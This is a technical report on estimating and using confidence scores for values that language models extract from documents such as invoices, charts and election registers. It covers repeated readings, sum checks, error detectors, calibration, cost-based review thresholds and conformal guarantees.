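Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used a language model to extract 5,489,881 facts, such as temperature ranges and toxicity to pets, from species descriptions for a database of tropical plants and animals. The database relies on the model's confidence labels, which were "high" for 81.57% of the facts and "medium" for 18.43%. Wang prompted the model to leave out anything of low confidence. All of the facts were still waiting for human review when the paper appeared.

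The labels follow a sensible pattern. For several traits that the text states as a number, more than 99% of rows are "high", while for traits that take some inference, such as how hard a plant is to propagate, the share is between 41% and 67%. Wang also reports two small audits. In one, the quoted evidence supported the value in all 100 rows, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%. In the other, all 50 rows on safety-related traits looked acceptable. But users of the labels need to know whether "medium" rows are wrong more often than "high" ones, and an audit that finds no errors can't show this.

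Stated confidence can also distort the choice of model. Wang compared two models on 19 species and chose one partly because it rated 84.9% of its rows "high", against 80–82% for the other. The chosen model was also faster, and the quality of the two models' rows was about the same. Still, a buyer who compares products this way will favour the one with the highest stated confidence.

### Reading the page more than once

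Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so repeated readings of the same page can differ, and the system can use these differences as a sign of uncertainty. In *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026) ran TinyChart, a specialised chart-reading model, 20 times on each of 1,000 charts. At least one reading differed from the others for 99.4% of the charts, and the number of rows or columns varied for 49.0%.

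Their method lines up the tables from up to 20 readings, takes the median for each cell, and measures doubt by the relative median absolute deviation:

doubt = median distance of the readings from their median / size of the median

Using the median distance from the median suits charts, where a value estimated from a curve may come out as 41.8 one time and 42.1 the next. It works badly on invoices, where an amount is either right or wrong. Suppose five readings of the first line item give 1250, 1250, 1260, 1250 and 1250. The median is 1250 and the distances from it are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, so the median distance is 0, the same as if all five readings agreed. It would still be 0 if two of the five readings were different. Counting votes makes more sense here, and gives 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

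Berkane and colleagues ignore missing readings when they compute a cell's doubt, and they keep any row that appears in at least 20% of the readings. If the row with 1,800.00 were missing from three of five readings, the combined table would still contain it, with a doubt of zero, because the other two readings agree. An invoice system should instead count a missing row as a disagreement, which would give this row a confidence score of 0.4.

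Even on charts the signal was modest. The correlation between doubt and accuracy was between −0.30 and −0.37, depending on how the researchers summarised the cells of a chart, and they didn't report it for single cells. The extra readings cost roughly 4 to 16 times as much as a single reading, but they improved the values, in the best case from 35.08 to 43.17 out of 100.

An error that the model repeats in every reading is a bigger problem. If a supplier prints the delivery date where other suppliers print the due date, the model may return the delivery date, 14 September, as the due date in all five readings, and the vote count then gives the wrong date a perfect score. Berkane and colleagues warn that measured uncertainty can be low when a model is consistently wrong.

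A study of general-knowledge answers gives some idea of how common this is. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared each claim in a model's answer with 20 further answers from the same model, and had people judge 2,000 of the claims. People judged 5.8% of the claims to be wrong even in the group that the other answers contradicted least.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. An older paper, *Uncertainty Quantification in Table Structure Recognition* (Ajayi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested five versions of one model, trained on tables with ruling lines added or removed. A cell's score was the share of the five that drew roughly the same box around it. When all five agreed, the cell was right only a little over 80% of the time. All five started from the same model, which may partly explain why they agreed on wrong answers.

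A person and a machine can also make the same error. *Table Vision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) describes a Minnesota register from 1889–90 in which a damaged 42 looks like a 12. A typist and Amazon's Textract software both read it as 12, so comparing their readings would not have caught the error, but the printed total at the foot of the column did.

### Looking for the value in the source text

A system can also search the page's text for the extracted value. If the value isn't there, the model may have invented or altered it. The search is most useful when the value and the text come from separate readings of the page. For example, if a vision-language model reads 1,260.00 from the image and a recognition engine's transcription has 1,250.00, the mismatch is a good reason for a low score. If the value was extracted from the transcription itself, finding it there doesn't show that the transcription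 is correct.

In Wang's database, 98.87% of the rows come with a quote as evidence, and 90.12% of those quotes occur word for word in the species description. It is surprising that the rest don't, because the pipeline was supposed to reject any row whose quote didn't match exactly. The check did reject 1,025,226 proposed values, or 9.46% of the total.

A real quote can still fail to support the value, as with the wrong due date. Short values also match by accident, because a quantity of 2 appears on almost any page. A match is also only as reliable as the source text. Another language model had written Wang's species descriptions, so a perfect match there shows only that the second model copied the first model's text correctly.

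### Checking the sums

The example invoice has to satisfy three equations. The line items add up to the subtotal, the tax is 20% of the subtotal, and the subtotal plus the tax is the total. If text recognition misreads 1,250.00 as 1,260.00, the first equation fails by 10.00 and the other two hold. The subtotal appears in all three, so it is probably right, and the error is probably in one of the line items.

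The size of the difference also helps locate the error. Zhou and Snyder show that a single wrong digit produces a difference with exactly one non-zero digit, while two swapped digits produce a difference divisible by 9 (for example, reading 1,250 as 1,520 gives 270). A difference of 10.00 therefore suggests that one tens digit is off by one. The system can lower the scores of the three line items and have a second reader look at their tens digits first.

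The lost row leaves a difference of 1,800.00 between the subtotal and the sum of the extracted rows, as long as the software read the subtotal from the page. If it calculated the subtotal from those rows, the two figures will match and the check will miss the lost row.

Sums can't check the due date, but the software can compare it with the supplier's payment terms if the buyer has them on file. To check the booking, the software needs the rule that the cost must equal the subtotal whenever the buyer can reclaim the tax.

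The largest test of sum checks in this report uses election returns. Zhou and Snyder work with old printed registers in which each column of votes ends in a total. A vision-language model reads the column, and the system accepts it only if the rows add up exactly to the printed total. If they don't, a second reader checks every cell. If both readers agree on every cell, the system releases the column with a flag, because the mistake is probably in the register. Otherwise it withholds the column.

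Of 2,201 columns from Wisconsin, the system accepted 2,042, flagged 118 and withheld 41. Official returns were available for 934 of the accepted columns, and the sums matched in 933. In the other, the rows added up to 20,690 votes, but the official figure was 20,890. This comparison also covers only sums, so it would not detect if two townships' votes were swapped.

The check works so well because a wrong column can pass only if two errors cancel each other out. If errors are independent and as rare as in the general elections Zhou and Snyder studied, the check cuts the share of wrong cells in an accepted column of average length (47 rows) to at most about 1/38 of the original rate. For a column of 693 rows, they can guarantee only a cut to 0.81 of the original rate. Most invoices have short columns, so the check should work well on them.

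The main objection is that a sum can come out right by coincidence and make an unsupported value look certain. Zhou and Snyder found several cases. One typist moved six figures by a row each, and the column still added up. One program dropped five figures worth 50 in total and read a 30 as an 80, so the errors cancelled out. The worst results came from three badly scanned pages of 1888 returns. The sums matched in 23 columns read by open-source programs, but all 23 columns were wrong. In 16 of them, the program had mistaken another number for the printed total.

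A passed check is therefore strong evidence that a value is correct when the reader gets nearly everything right, but weak evidence when it gets most things wrong. On an invoice, the system should at least confirm that the number it uses as the subtotal is next to the word "Subtotal".

Software can also use the total to fill a gap, but the calculated value will pass the sum check even if it is wrong. If a stain covers the second line item, the software can work out 4,200.00 − 1,250.00 − 1,150.00 = 1,800.00. But if it has misread the first item as 1,260.00, it will fill in 1,790.00, and the invoice will pass the check with two wrong amounts. Zhou and Snyder left such a cell empty in an Iowa register, although the other 75 rows and the printed total implied a value of 267. A system that does fill gaps should label the value as calculated and leave the sum check out of that value's confidence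 score.

### Training an error detector

A language model computes a long list of internal numbers, called hidden states, for every token it reads or writes. These numbers tend to differ somewhat between right and wrong outputs, and a small classifier can learn the difference from labelled examples. The organisation has to run an open-weight model to do this, because a provider that only returns text doesn't give access to the hidden states.

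Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Deep Dive*, built a detector of this kind, named SCAPE, for values that a model extracts from text. It works in four steps:

1. For each extracted value, the software collects the hidden states from several layers of the model.
2. A small classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the value is wrong. The researchers trained these classifiers on 50 labelled examples per query.
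3. Another 150 labelled examples show which combinations of estimates go with right values and which with wrong ones.
4. The system flags a new value if its combination doesn't rule out an error.

An improved version also uses disagreement between the layers. If three layers estimate 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, a majority vote would accept the value, but the spread suggests that a reviewer should check it.

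The user sets the share of errors that the system may miss, which is 15% by default. On a set of medical device filings, correcting the flagged values raised the share of correct values from 96.5% to 99.0%, and the system also flagged 3.2% of the correct values. On texts that a language model had written from database tables, the share rose from 93.8% to 99.3%. For long contracts it rose from 66.1% to 98.3%, but the researchers had also changed how the system splits and merges these documents, so the gain isn't all due to the detector. A stricter setting requires more review. On the database texts, reviewing 9.2% of the data made 97.5% of the values correct, while reaching 99.8% required reviewing 31%.

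Chao and colleagues present the 15% as a guarantee, but it is weaker than it sounds. Correction removed about 89% of the errors in the database texts but only about 71% in the filings, against a target of 85%. If 3.5% of values are wrong, 150 labelled examples contain only about five errors, too few to estimate reliably what share of errors the method catches. The formula for setting the level also counts all labelled values, while the proof counts only the wrong ones. When errors are this rare, covering 85% of all values does little to ensure that 85% of the errors are covered. An organisation that adopts the method should measure the share of known errors that the method flags.

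Zhang and colleagues take their labels from repetition. Their detector, SpanUQ, learns to predict how often a model would contradict itself, without the need to run it 20 times. To make the training data, they generated one main answer and 20 further answers to each question. A second model split the main answer into claims and judged whether each of the 20 supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label for a claim is:

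doubt = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

If 12 answers support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 don't mention it, the doubt is 4/16, or 0.25. After training on about 256,000 such claims, the detector finds and scores each claim in a new answer in a single pass. Training requires no human labels, but if all 20 answers make the same false claim, its doubt is zero, and the detector is trained to give similar claims low doubt scores.

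### Which signal ranks errors best

Zhang and colleagues compared several signals on the same answers from one model, Qwen3-14B. The questions were about general knowledge, so the signals may rank differently on invoices.

The second column of the table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen doubtful claim scores worse than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 0.5. A claim counts as doubtful if repeated answers contradicted it at least half the time. The last column is based on human judges, who rated 18.6% of the claims wrong. It shows the share of those errors a reviewer would encounter by checking the 20% of claims with the worst scores, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

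| Signal | AUROC against repeated answers | Share of human-judged errors in the most doubtful 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 55% |
| Token probabilities (entropy) | 0.603 | 35% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.808 | 31% |
| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 29% |
| Model judges its own answer true or false | 0.526 | 28% |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 20% |

The trained detector is well ahead on both measures, but the order of the other methods depends on the measure. Agreement between repeated answers does much better than token probabilities in the second column, but the labels there also come from repeated answers, which favours agreement. Against human judgement, it does slightly worse than token probabilities. The test also put agreement at a disadvantage by giving every claim in an answer the same score. On an invoice, each extracted value could have its own vote, which might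 work considerably better.

Self-assessment did poorly throughout. When asked whether its own claims were true, the model labeled 93.8% of them true. With another model, Mistral-7B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing.

Chao and colleagues ran a test that is closer to document work, but they compared only methods that use hidden states and did not include token probabilities or sum checks. The version of SCAPE that includes disagreement between layers performed best, ahead of a simple majority vote and a method that calibrated each layer separately.

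An organisation can run the missing comparison itself on a few hundred documents whose correct values are known. It records every signal for each extracted value, then counts how many of the errors fall among the 10% or 20% of values with the lowest confidence under each signal. It should test amounts, dates and names separately, because a sum check that works very well for amounts doesn't help with dates.

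### Calibration

A signal can rank errors well and still give misleading numbers. Suppose a system scores 5,000 values, and someone checks all of them against the source pages:

| Score | Values | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 880 | 88% | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 3,880 | 97% | 0.02 |

This is a reliability table. The expected calibration error summarises it as the average gap, weighted by the number of values in each group:

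(1,000/5,000) × 0.07 + (4,000/5,000) × 0.02 = 0.014 + 0.016 = 0.03

With an error of 0.03, the scores imply 50 + 40 = 90 wrong values, but the table has 120 + 120 = 240. When most values are right, even a small gap in the score can mean more than twice as many wrong values as expected, so it helps to look at the wrong values directly.

A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful, either. Of these 5,000 values, 95.2% are right. A system that gave every value a score of 0.952 would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which values to check.

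To recalibrate, the organisation has people check a sample of values and uses the results to correct the scores. The simplest correction replaces each score with the share of values in its group that were right, so that 0.95 becomes 0.88 and 0.99 becomes 0.97. Another common method, temperature scaling, converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number and converts the result back. Dividing by 1.5 turns 0.95 into 0.88 and 0.99 into 0.96. This method needs fewer labels because it fits only one number, but it can't match every group exactly, which is why 0.99 becomes 0.96 instead of 0.97. Neither correction changes the order of the values in this example, so if the wrong due date ranked high before the correction, it will still rank high afterwards.

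The same approach combines several signals into one score. Values that pass the sum check form one group if two readers agree on them and another if the readers disagree. Each group's score is the share of its values that are correct. With more than a few signals, the groups get too small, and a simple statistical model such as logistic regression can replace them.

### Why new layouts break it

Recalibration assumes that new documents resemble the labelled ones. Chao and colleagues make their guarantee on the condition that the labelled and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new supplier with a different invoice design breaks that condition, and a new scanner or an update to the model can break it too.

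The 4,000 values with a score of 0.99 show how this can go unnoticed. Suppose 3,600 of them come from existing suppliers, and 99% of those are right. The other 400 come from a new supplier, and only 79% of those are right. The total is 3,564 + 316 = 3,880 right values, the same 97% as in the table. The recalibrated score of 0.97 is too low for the existing suppliers and much too high for the new one. If the organisation had collected its labels before the new supplier arrived, it would have kept the score at 0.99 and expected 4 errors in the new supplier's 400 values, when there were actually 84.

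A separate reliability table for each supplier would reveal the difference, but it requires many checked values. If 97 out of 100 checked values are right, the true share could plausibly be from 92% to 99%. Few buyers can check 100 values for every supplier, let alone for every field. It is more practical to keep one table for layouts the system has processed many times and another for layouts it has rarely seen. On a supplier's first invoice, a score of 0.99 for the due date reflects only how the system performed on other companies' documents.

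## Deciding which values go to a person

The organisation has to decide how low a value's confidence score must be before a person checks the value. A single threshold, such as the 0.8 that AWS suggests, is simple, but a separate threshold for each field is better because an error in an item description usually costs far less than an error in the amount payable. The organisation can calculate each threshold from the cost of a review, the cost of an error and the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers should also check a small random sample of the values above the threshold, because otherwise nobody finds out how many of those are wrong.

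### How much to review

Suppose a system extracts 10,000 values in a month and gets 300 of them wrong. The 1,000 values with the lowest scores contain 180 of these errors, and the next 1,000 contain another 60. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong values they see and wrongly change 1% of the right ones.

| Values reviewed | Errors among them | Errors never reviewed | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Errors left |
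|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 120 | 36 | 8 | 164 |
| 2,000 | 240 | 60 | 48 | 18 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0 | 60 | 97 | 157 |

The first 1,000 reviews remove a net 136 errors, and the next 1,000 remove a net 39. Reviewing the remaining 8,000 values would increase the number of errors, because reviewers would correct 48 of the 60 errors there but change about 79 correct values to wrong ones. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes in any group of values where fewer than about 1.2% are wrong.

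That result depends heavily on the rate of false corrections. If reviewers wrongly changed only 0.1% of the correct values, reviewing everything would leave about 70 errors, while reviewing 2,000 values would leave 110. An organisation should measure this rate before having people check everything to be safe.

When people review 1,000 values, 120 of the 164 remaining errors are in values that scored too high to be sent for review. Even perfect reviewers would leave those 120. Better scores would help slightly more. If the lowest-scored 1,000 values contained 240 errors instead of 180, the same imperfect reviewers would leave about 116. The wrong due date on the example invoice is typical of the errors that reviewers never see, and a check against the supplier's payment terms would be more likely to catch it than extra training for the reviewers.

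Lonkar recommends plotting the error rate among accepted values against the share of values accepted. In this example, the system accepts 90% of values with an error rate of 1.33%, or 80% with an error rate of 0.75%. A vendor who quotes only the error rate can make it look low by accepting few values.

Raising the threshold can also increase the error rate among accepted values. If the next 1,000 values sent to review contained only 5 errors instead of 60, the system would accept 8,000 values with 115 errors, and the error rate would rise from 1.33% to 1.44%. This happens when the scores rank errors poorly in that range, which is a reason to check the curve on real documents.

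### When a review pays for itself

Lonkar derives a simple rule for a single value. Let q be the probability that the value is right, L the loss if an error gets through, c the cost of a review, and r the probability that the value is still wrong after review. Accepting the value costs (1 − q) × L on average, and reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review is therefore cheaper when

q < 1 − r − c/L

In this form, r is a fixed number. But a reviewer can only miss an error that exists, so r should be smaller for values that are probably right. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors they see, then r = (1 − d) × (1 − q), and the rule becomes

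review if 1 − q > c / (d × L)

A value is worth sending to a person when the probability that it is wrong is greater than the cost of the review divided by the product of the reviewer's catch rate and the loss from an uncaught error.

Suppose a review costs 0.50, a wrong due date costs 40 in late fees and staff time, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. A review then saves more than it costs when the chance of an error is above 0.50 / (0.8 × 40) = 0.0156, so a person should check every due date with a calibrated score below about 0.984. The wrong date in the example evidence packet had a score of 0.97. Reviewing a date with that score saves 0.03 × 0.8 × 40 = 0.96 on average, which is more than the 0.50 it costs. With a threshold of 0.8, the wrong date would have skipped review.

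At a catch rate of 0.31, which the section on organising the work discusses further, the limit rises to 0.50 / (0.31 × 40) = 0.0403. Review is then worth its cost only for scores below about 0.960. Checking the date with a score of 0.97 would save 0.37 on average but cost 0.50, so under the rule it is accepted without review.

Skipping review of a due date with a score of 0.97 reduces the workload but leaves an expected loss of 1.20. Because reviewers are a poor way to reduce that loss, the organisation needs another control for these values or a change in the work that raises the catch rate. Suppose an automatic comparison with the payment terms costs 0.05 per invoice and catches half of the wrong due dates. It is worth its cost whenever the probability of an error is above 0.05 / (0.5 × 40) = 0.0025, which is probably true of most invoices.

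The rule so far ignores false corrections. If reviewers wrongly change a share f of right values, and such a change costs as much as any other error, review pays when

1 − q > (c/L + f) / (d + f)

If f is 1%, the threshold for the due date falls from 0.984 to 0.972 at a catch rate of 0.8, and from 0.960 to 0.930 at a catch rate of 0.31.

All of these thresholds assume a calibrated score. In the earlier example of a new supplier, values with a score of 0.99 were right only 79% of the time. The rule would accept a due date with that score, although reviewing it would save 0.21 × 0.8 × 40 = 6.72 on average. Lonkar also warns that differences in reviewers' skill, errors that occur together and delays in the queue can make the simple rule inaccurate. The loss from an error is usually the hardest number to estimate, but a rough figure is enough to distinguish fields where an error costs 2 from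 fields where it costs 200.

### A threshold for each field

The table applies the rule to five fields on the example invoice, with a review cost of 0.50, a catch rate of 0.8 and no false corrections. The losses are hypothetical.

| Field | Loss from an error | Review if the score is below |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank account | 2,000 | 0.9997 |
| Total | 200 | 0.997 |
| Due date | 40 | 0.984 |
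| Item description | 2 | 0.69 |
| Delivery date | 0.50 | Never |

Under the same assumptions, a threshold of 0.8 suits a field where an error costs about 3. It sends too many item descriptions to reviewers and far too few totals.

The threshold for the bank account is too fine to use, because few organisations could check enough values to tell a true accuracy of 0.9997 from one of 0.999. For a field like this, it is simpler to compare the account number with the supplier's record and have a person approve every new or changed account, whatever the score.

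Lonkar sorts fields into five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical, according to how the organisation uses the value. A date may matter little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. The delivery date on an invoice would likewise need a much higher threshold if the buyer used it to claim a penalty for late delivery.

Some problems should send a value to a person regardless of its confidence score. If the software stores the payroll payment in Lonkar's bank statement as money coming in, the account's running balance no longer adds up. The failed balance check sends the record to a reviewer, even if the rest of the statement has a high average score, and the system doesn't post the payment to the accounts until someone has resolved the error.

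The workload also depends on whether a low score sends only that value or the whole document to review. In the AWS package, one low-scored field sends the whole document. Under that rule, if each of an invoice's ten fields had an independent 10% chance of a low score, about 65% of invoices would go to review. The real share is usually lower because doubtful values tend to cluster on the same bad scans.

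However, checking a second field costs less once the page is open. If the extra check costs 0.10 instead of 0.50, the review threshold for the due date rises from 0.984 to 0.997. When an invoice is flagged, it therefore makes sense to also show the reviewer a few important fields whose own scores would not have triggered a review.

### When reviewers can't check everything

The cost rule may select more values than the reviewers have time to check. In Lonkar's approach, the organisation therefore chooses the threshold with the lowest total cost among those that keep both the workload and the errors in critical fields within set limits. If no threshold meets both limits, the system isn't fit for automatic acceptance under that policy. The organisation then needs more reviewers, better scores or a smaller set of documents, and it should not relax the limits after seeing the test results.

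If time is short, reviewers should start with the values where a review saves the most, and these are often not the ones with the lowest scores. The expected saving is the probability of an error times the catch rate times the loss:

| Value | Score | Loss | Expected saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.99 | 200 | 1.60 |
| Due date | 0.97 | 40 | 0.96 |
| Item description | 0.70 | 2 | 0.48 |

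A queue sorted by score would start with the item description, which isn't worth the 0.50 a review costs. If some reviews take much longer than others, sorting by saving per minute gives a better order.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, use a similar ranking for a different kind of document. Their system turns descriptions of security protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages safely, into formal models that a program can verify. A language model first fills in a structured form called the Protocol IR (intermediate representation), and a person reviews the form before the system generates the formal model. Each field of the form gets a review priority:

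priority = max(1 − evidence, 1 − consistency) × impact

Evidence is high if the source text supports the field directly, and consistency is high if the field fits the rest of the form. Impact measures how much an error would change the final result. Because the formula uses the maximum, good evidence for a field can't make up for a contradiction with the rest of the form.

Suppose the wrong due date has an evidence score of 1.0, because the date is on the page, but a consistency score of 0.2, because it conflicts with the payment terms. With an impact of 0.9, its priority is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An item description with evidence of 0.5, consistency of 1.0 and an impact of 0.2 has a priority of 0.10. If the buyer has no payment terms on file, nothing contradicts the wrong date, and its priority drops to zero.

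In one case from the paper, a mistake received strong evidence scores. A server sends an unencrypted greeting and an encrypted certificate together, and the language model put both into a single unencrypted message. The fields for that message scored well because the source text mentions every part of it. But the fields for some later checks had an evidence score of 0% and an impact of 100%, which gave them a priority of 100%. A reviewer who starts with those fields can trace the problem back to the message. The system's automatic checks can also mark a field for review even when the model's own confidence is high.

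Li and colleagues report how many corrections the forms needed, but not how many of the corrected fields had a high priority, so the value of the ranking remains unclear. Forms from three of the language models needed between 72 and 90 corrections per protocol on average, while forms from GPT-5.5 needed only 0.7. But the formal models built from the GPT-5.5 forms matched only about 49% of the verification checks in models that experts had written by hand. Some of the differences may be harmless, but Li and colleagues found that several models omitted details that matter for security. A ranking of existing fields can't prioritize details the system left out, as with the lost table row.

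### Values without a score

Some values arrive without a score, for example because a model returns only text or a request times out. Lonkar says a system should record the missing score as unavailable and apply an explicit policy. Recording it as zero would confuse "unknown" with "probably wrong" and distort any later calibration.

The more dangerous mistake is to let a value with no confidence score skip review by accident. A standard database query for scores below 0.8 won't return values whose scores are missing. If a software update stopped one field's scores from arriving, that field could suddenly disappear from the review queue, and reviewers would notice only that they had fewer values to check.

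Lonkar wants systems to hold a document for review or set it aside when something essential is missing or unknown, such as the source link for a critical field or the currency. Systems should do the same when the total has no confidence score. If an item description has no score, the organisation could reasonably accept the value and include it in the random sample.

Missing values also need their own rule. If the software finds no due date, there is no score to compare with the threshold, so the system should check that every required field is present. For line items, it can compare the number of extracted rows with the number that text recognition found on the page.

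### Does routing find the errors?

A threshold only helps if low-scoring values are wrong more often than high-scoring ones. There is surprisingly little direct evidence from document work that they are.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) describes a small test of using confidence scores to select items for human review. The test was part of preparing reference answers for 23 clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. For each item, a language model compared three candidate answers with the protocol, chose or wrote a final answer, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Human experts then reviewed the 40 items with the lowest scores and 24 random items from the rest. They confirmed 35 of the 40 low-scoring answers and all 24 random ones.

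The low-scored group had more errors, as expected, but the groups are too small to establish that the scores predict errors. If the scores were unrelated to errors, all five rejected answers would fall among the 40 low-scored items about 9% of the time. Finding no errors in the 24 random items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, close to the 12.5% found in the low-scored group. The groups also received different scrutiny, because both experts reviewed every random item but only one reviewed each low-scored item.

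Babaeipour and colleagues take the 35 confirmations as a sign that the model is robust, but the five rejections matter more to someone designing a review queue. If one low-scored value in eight is wrong, each error causes a loss of 40, and reviewers catch 80% of errors, then each review saves 4.00 on average. A team would have no reason to stop reviewing just because seven in eight reviews confirm the system's value.

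*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence, though from another task. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. The researchers checked 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries by hand and found about 42% of the formulas wrong in each sample. They then tested whether a language model could have identified which entries to check.

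The model labelled each formula right, wrong or uncertain, and suggested a replacement for those it labelled wrong or uncertain. A simulated reviewer checked malformed outputs first, then the formulas labelled uncertain, wrong and right, in that order. The table shows how much of each dataset the reviewer had to check before 90% of the formulas were correct.

| Method | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
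| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas newly written by the model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Model's verdicts and replacements, in verdict order | 20% | 5% |

Routing alone would not produce figures this good. Correcting 5% of the entries by hand can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, yet accuracy on MALLS rose from 58% to 90%, so at least 27 of the 32 points must have come from the model's own replacements. The simulated reviewer also corrected every error, which real reviewers don't.

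The verdicts still separated right from wrong fairly well. About half of the entries got the verdict "right", and more than 97% of those were correct, although over 40% of the original formulas were wrong. Prompts that told the model to be suspicious, such as to assume a formula was wrong until it failed to find a flaw, gave a significantly worse review order than neutral prompts. This suggests that a buyer who uses a model to check invoices should test a neutral prompt before a suspicious one.

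Automatic replacement is riskier on invoices, where most values are already correct. On a third dataset, whose formulas were all correct, the method introduced errors into up to 5% of the entries. If it did the same to 5% of the 9,700 correct values in the monthly example, it would add 485 errors to the 300 already there. For invoices, the model should therefore only be used to select which values a person sees, with its replacement shown as a suggestion at most. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the method on a small labelled sample before using it on new data.

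Wang and colleagues sort pages into automatic acceptance, spot-checks and mandatory review by combining four signals: agreement between several models, the stability of the result over successive corrections, the consistency of the recognised text and the number of broken rules. Adding a spot-check queue to a single threshold is sensible because people then regularly check pages that are probably right.

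Wang and colleagues don't report the size of the queues or the error rate in any of them, so their account can't show how well the routing works. They could also be selective, keeping roughly 100,000 of about 10 million pages, mostly chosen for their layout and content. Accounts payable has less leeway because a buyer has to pay every valid invoice, including the blurred ones.

### A threshold with a guarantee

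An organisation may want to promise that no more than a certain share of values will be both wrong and accepted. Lonkar draws on conformal risk control, a statistical method that can set a threshold for this purpose:

1. People check n randomly chosen values and record which are wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, the software counts the checked values that are wrong but would be accepted.
3. It chooses the lowest threshold at which (count + 1) / (n + 1) is no greater than the permitted share.

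With 1,999 checked values and a permitted share of 0.5%, the count can be at most 9, because (9 + 1) / 2,000 = 0.005. The 1 is added because the next value may itself be an accepted error. With only 99 checked values, the method can't guarantee a share below 1%, even if the count is zero.

The guarantee assumes that the checked values and the new ones are exchangeable and that the checks themselves are correct. New suppliers and new scanners break exchangeability. Values from the same invoice also tend to be wrong together, so it is safer to treat each document as one unit and count the accepted documents that contain an error.

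The method also requires that raising the threshold never increases the quantity being limited. The number of accepted errors meets this requirement, but the error rate among accepted values doesn't, since it went up in an earlier example when the threshold rose. The guarantee therefore limits accepted errors as a share of all values. If the system accepts only half of the values, a limit of 0.5% allows up to 1% of the accepted ones to be wrong. The limit is also an average over all documents, so the error rate on one supplier's invoices can be much higher. Errors that reviewers miss aren't counted.

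A related method, conformal prediction, produces a list of candidates that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose the software ranks the dates on each of 99 invoices by how likely they are to be the due date, and people identify the right one. To reach a probability of 95%, the software uses the shortest list length that includes the right date on at least 95 of the 99 invoices. If that length is two, reviewers see the top two dates on each new invoice. A reviewer who sees 14 September and 14 October side by side, each with its label, has a good chance of choosing correctly.

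Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* how to spend less time checking candidates. People check the top candidate on every invoice, then the next one on each invoice where they haven't yet found the right date, and so on until they have found it on 95 invoices. They can leave the other four unfinished, and the resulting list length is exactly the same as after a complete check.

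In tests on search results, mathematical solutions and model settings, this approach took 15% to 82% fewer checks than going through the examples one at a time. The largest reduction came on mathematical problems with 256 candidate solutions each. The approach can save far fewer checks on an invoice with three dates, but it could help with contracts, where dozens of passages might contain the answer.

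### Learning only from flagged values

Calibration and conformal methods need checked values from the whole range of scores. Reviewers' ordinary work is the easiest source of checked values, but it covers only those that score below the threshold.

In the monthly example, reviewers see 1,000 flagged values and change 152 of them, of which 144 were errors and 8 were right. The organisation can't use the record of these changes to estimate the errors in the other 9,000 values, because it would look the same whether there were 20, 120 or 500. The record is also inaccurate for the flagged values, since it lists the 36 errors that reviewers missed as correct.

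The problem gets worse if the organisation uses this record to adjust its threshold. Suppose reviewers confirm nearly every value with a score between 0.75 and 0.80, and the organisation lowers the threshold to 0.75. Reviewers will no longer check values in that range, so if a new supplier's invoices later produce errors there, they won't appear in the record. Wang and colleagues use their reviewers' findings to adjust confidence thresholds, so their system could also miss such errors unless someone checks a sample of the automatically accepted pages.

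The remedy is to send a random sample of the accepted values to reviewers and record each value's probability of being selected. If the system selects 2% of the 9,000 accepted values, reviewers get 180, and each represents 50. Three errors in that sample would suggest about 150 among all accepted values, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30 to 430. Combining several months of samples narrows the range.

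The organisation can sample important fields at a higher rate, for example 10% of totals and 1% of item descriptions. Lonkar points out that any overall estimate must correct for the different rates, so that each sampled total counts for 10 values and each sampled description for 100. The reliability table needs the same weights when the organisation recalibrates its scores.

These extra reviews narrowly fail the cost rule. About 1.3% of the accepted values are wrong, so with a loss of 40 per wrong value and a catch rate of 0.8, each sampled review saves about 0.43 on average and costs 0.50. Together, the 180 reviews cost about 13 a month more than they save.

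## Marking doubtful values on the screen

When a due date scores below its threshold, the invoice goes to a reviewer. The screen may show ten fields, a page image and a parsed table, so the reviewer needs to know where to look. AWS's package uses red and green boxes for this. A designer could also mark a single digit or a whole row, print the score, state the reason for the doubt, or put the doubtful field at the top of the list.

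For invoices, it is probably best to mark the extracted value, give the reason in a few words and hide the score. Experiments support only parts of this advice. Translators corrected more serious errors when the screen marked doubtful text, but they didn't work consistently faster. In a test with medical questions, shading doubtful words made people more likely to accept the machine's answer, and none of the ways tested for showing doubt made their own answers more accurate.

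### How much of the invoice to mark

| What the screen marks | Where it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| One character | The misread 6 in 1,260.00 | The wrong due date, where every character is right |
| One extracted value | The wrong due date | The lost row, which has no value to mark |
| A row or a table | The lost row, if the mark covers the whole table | The reviewer still has to search for the error |
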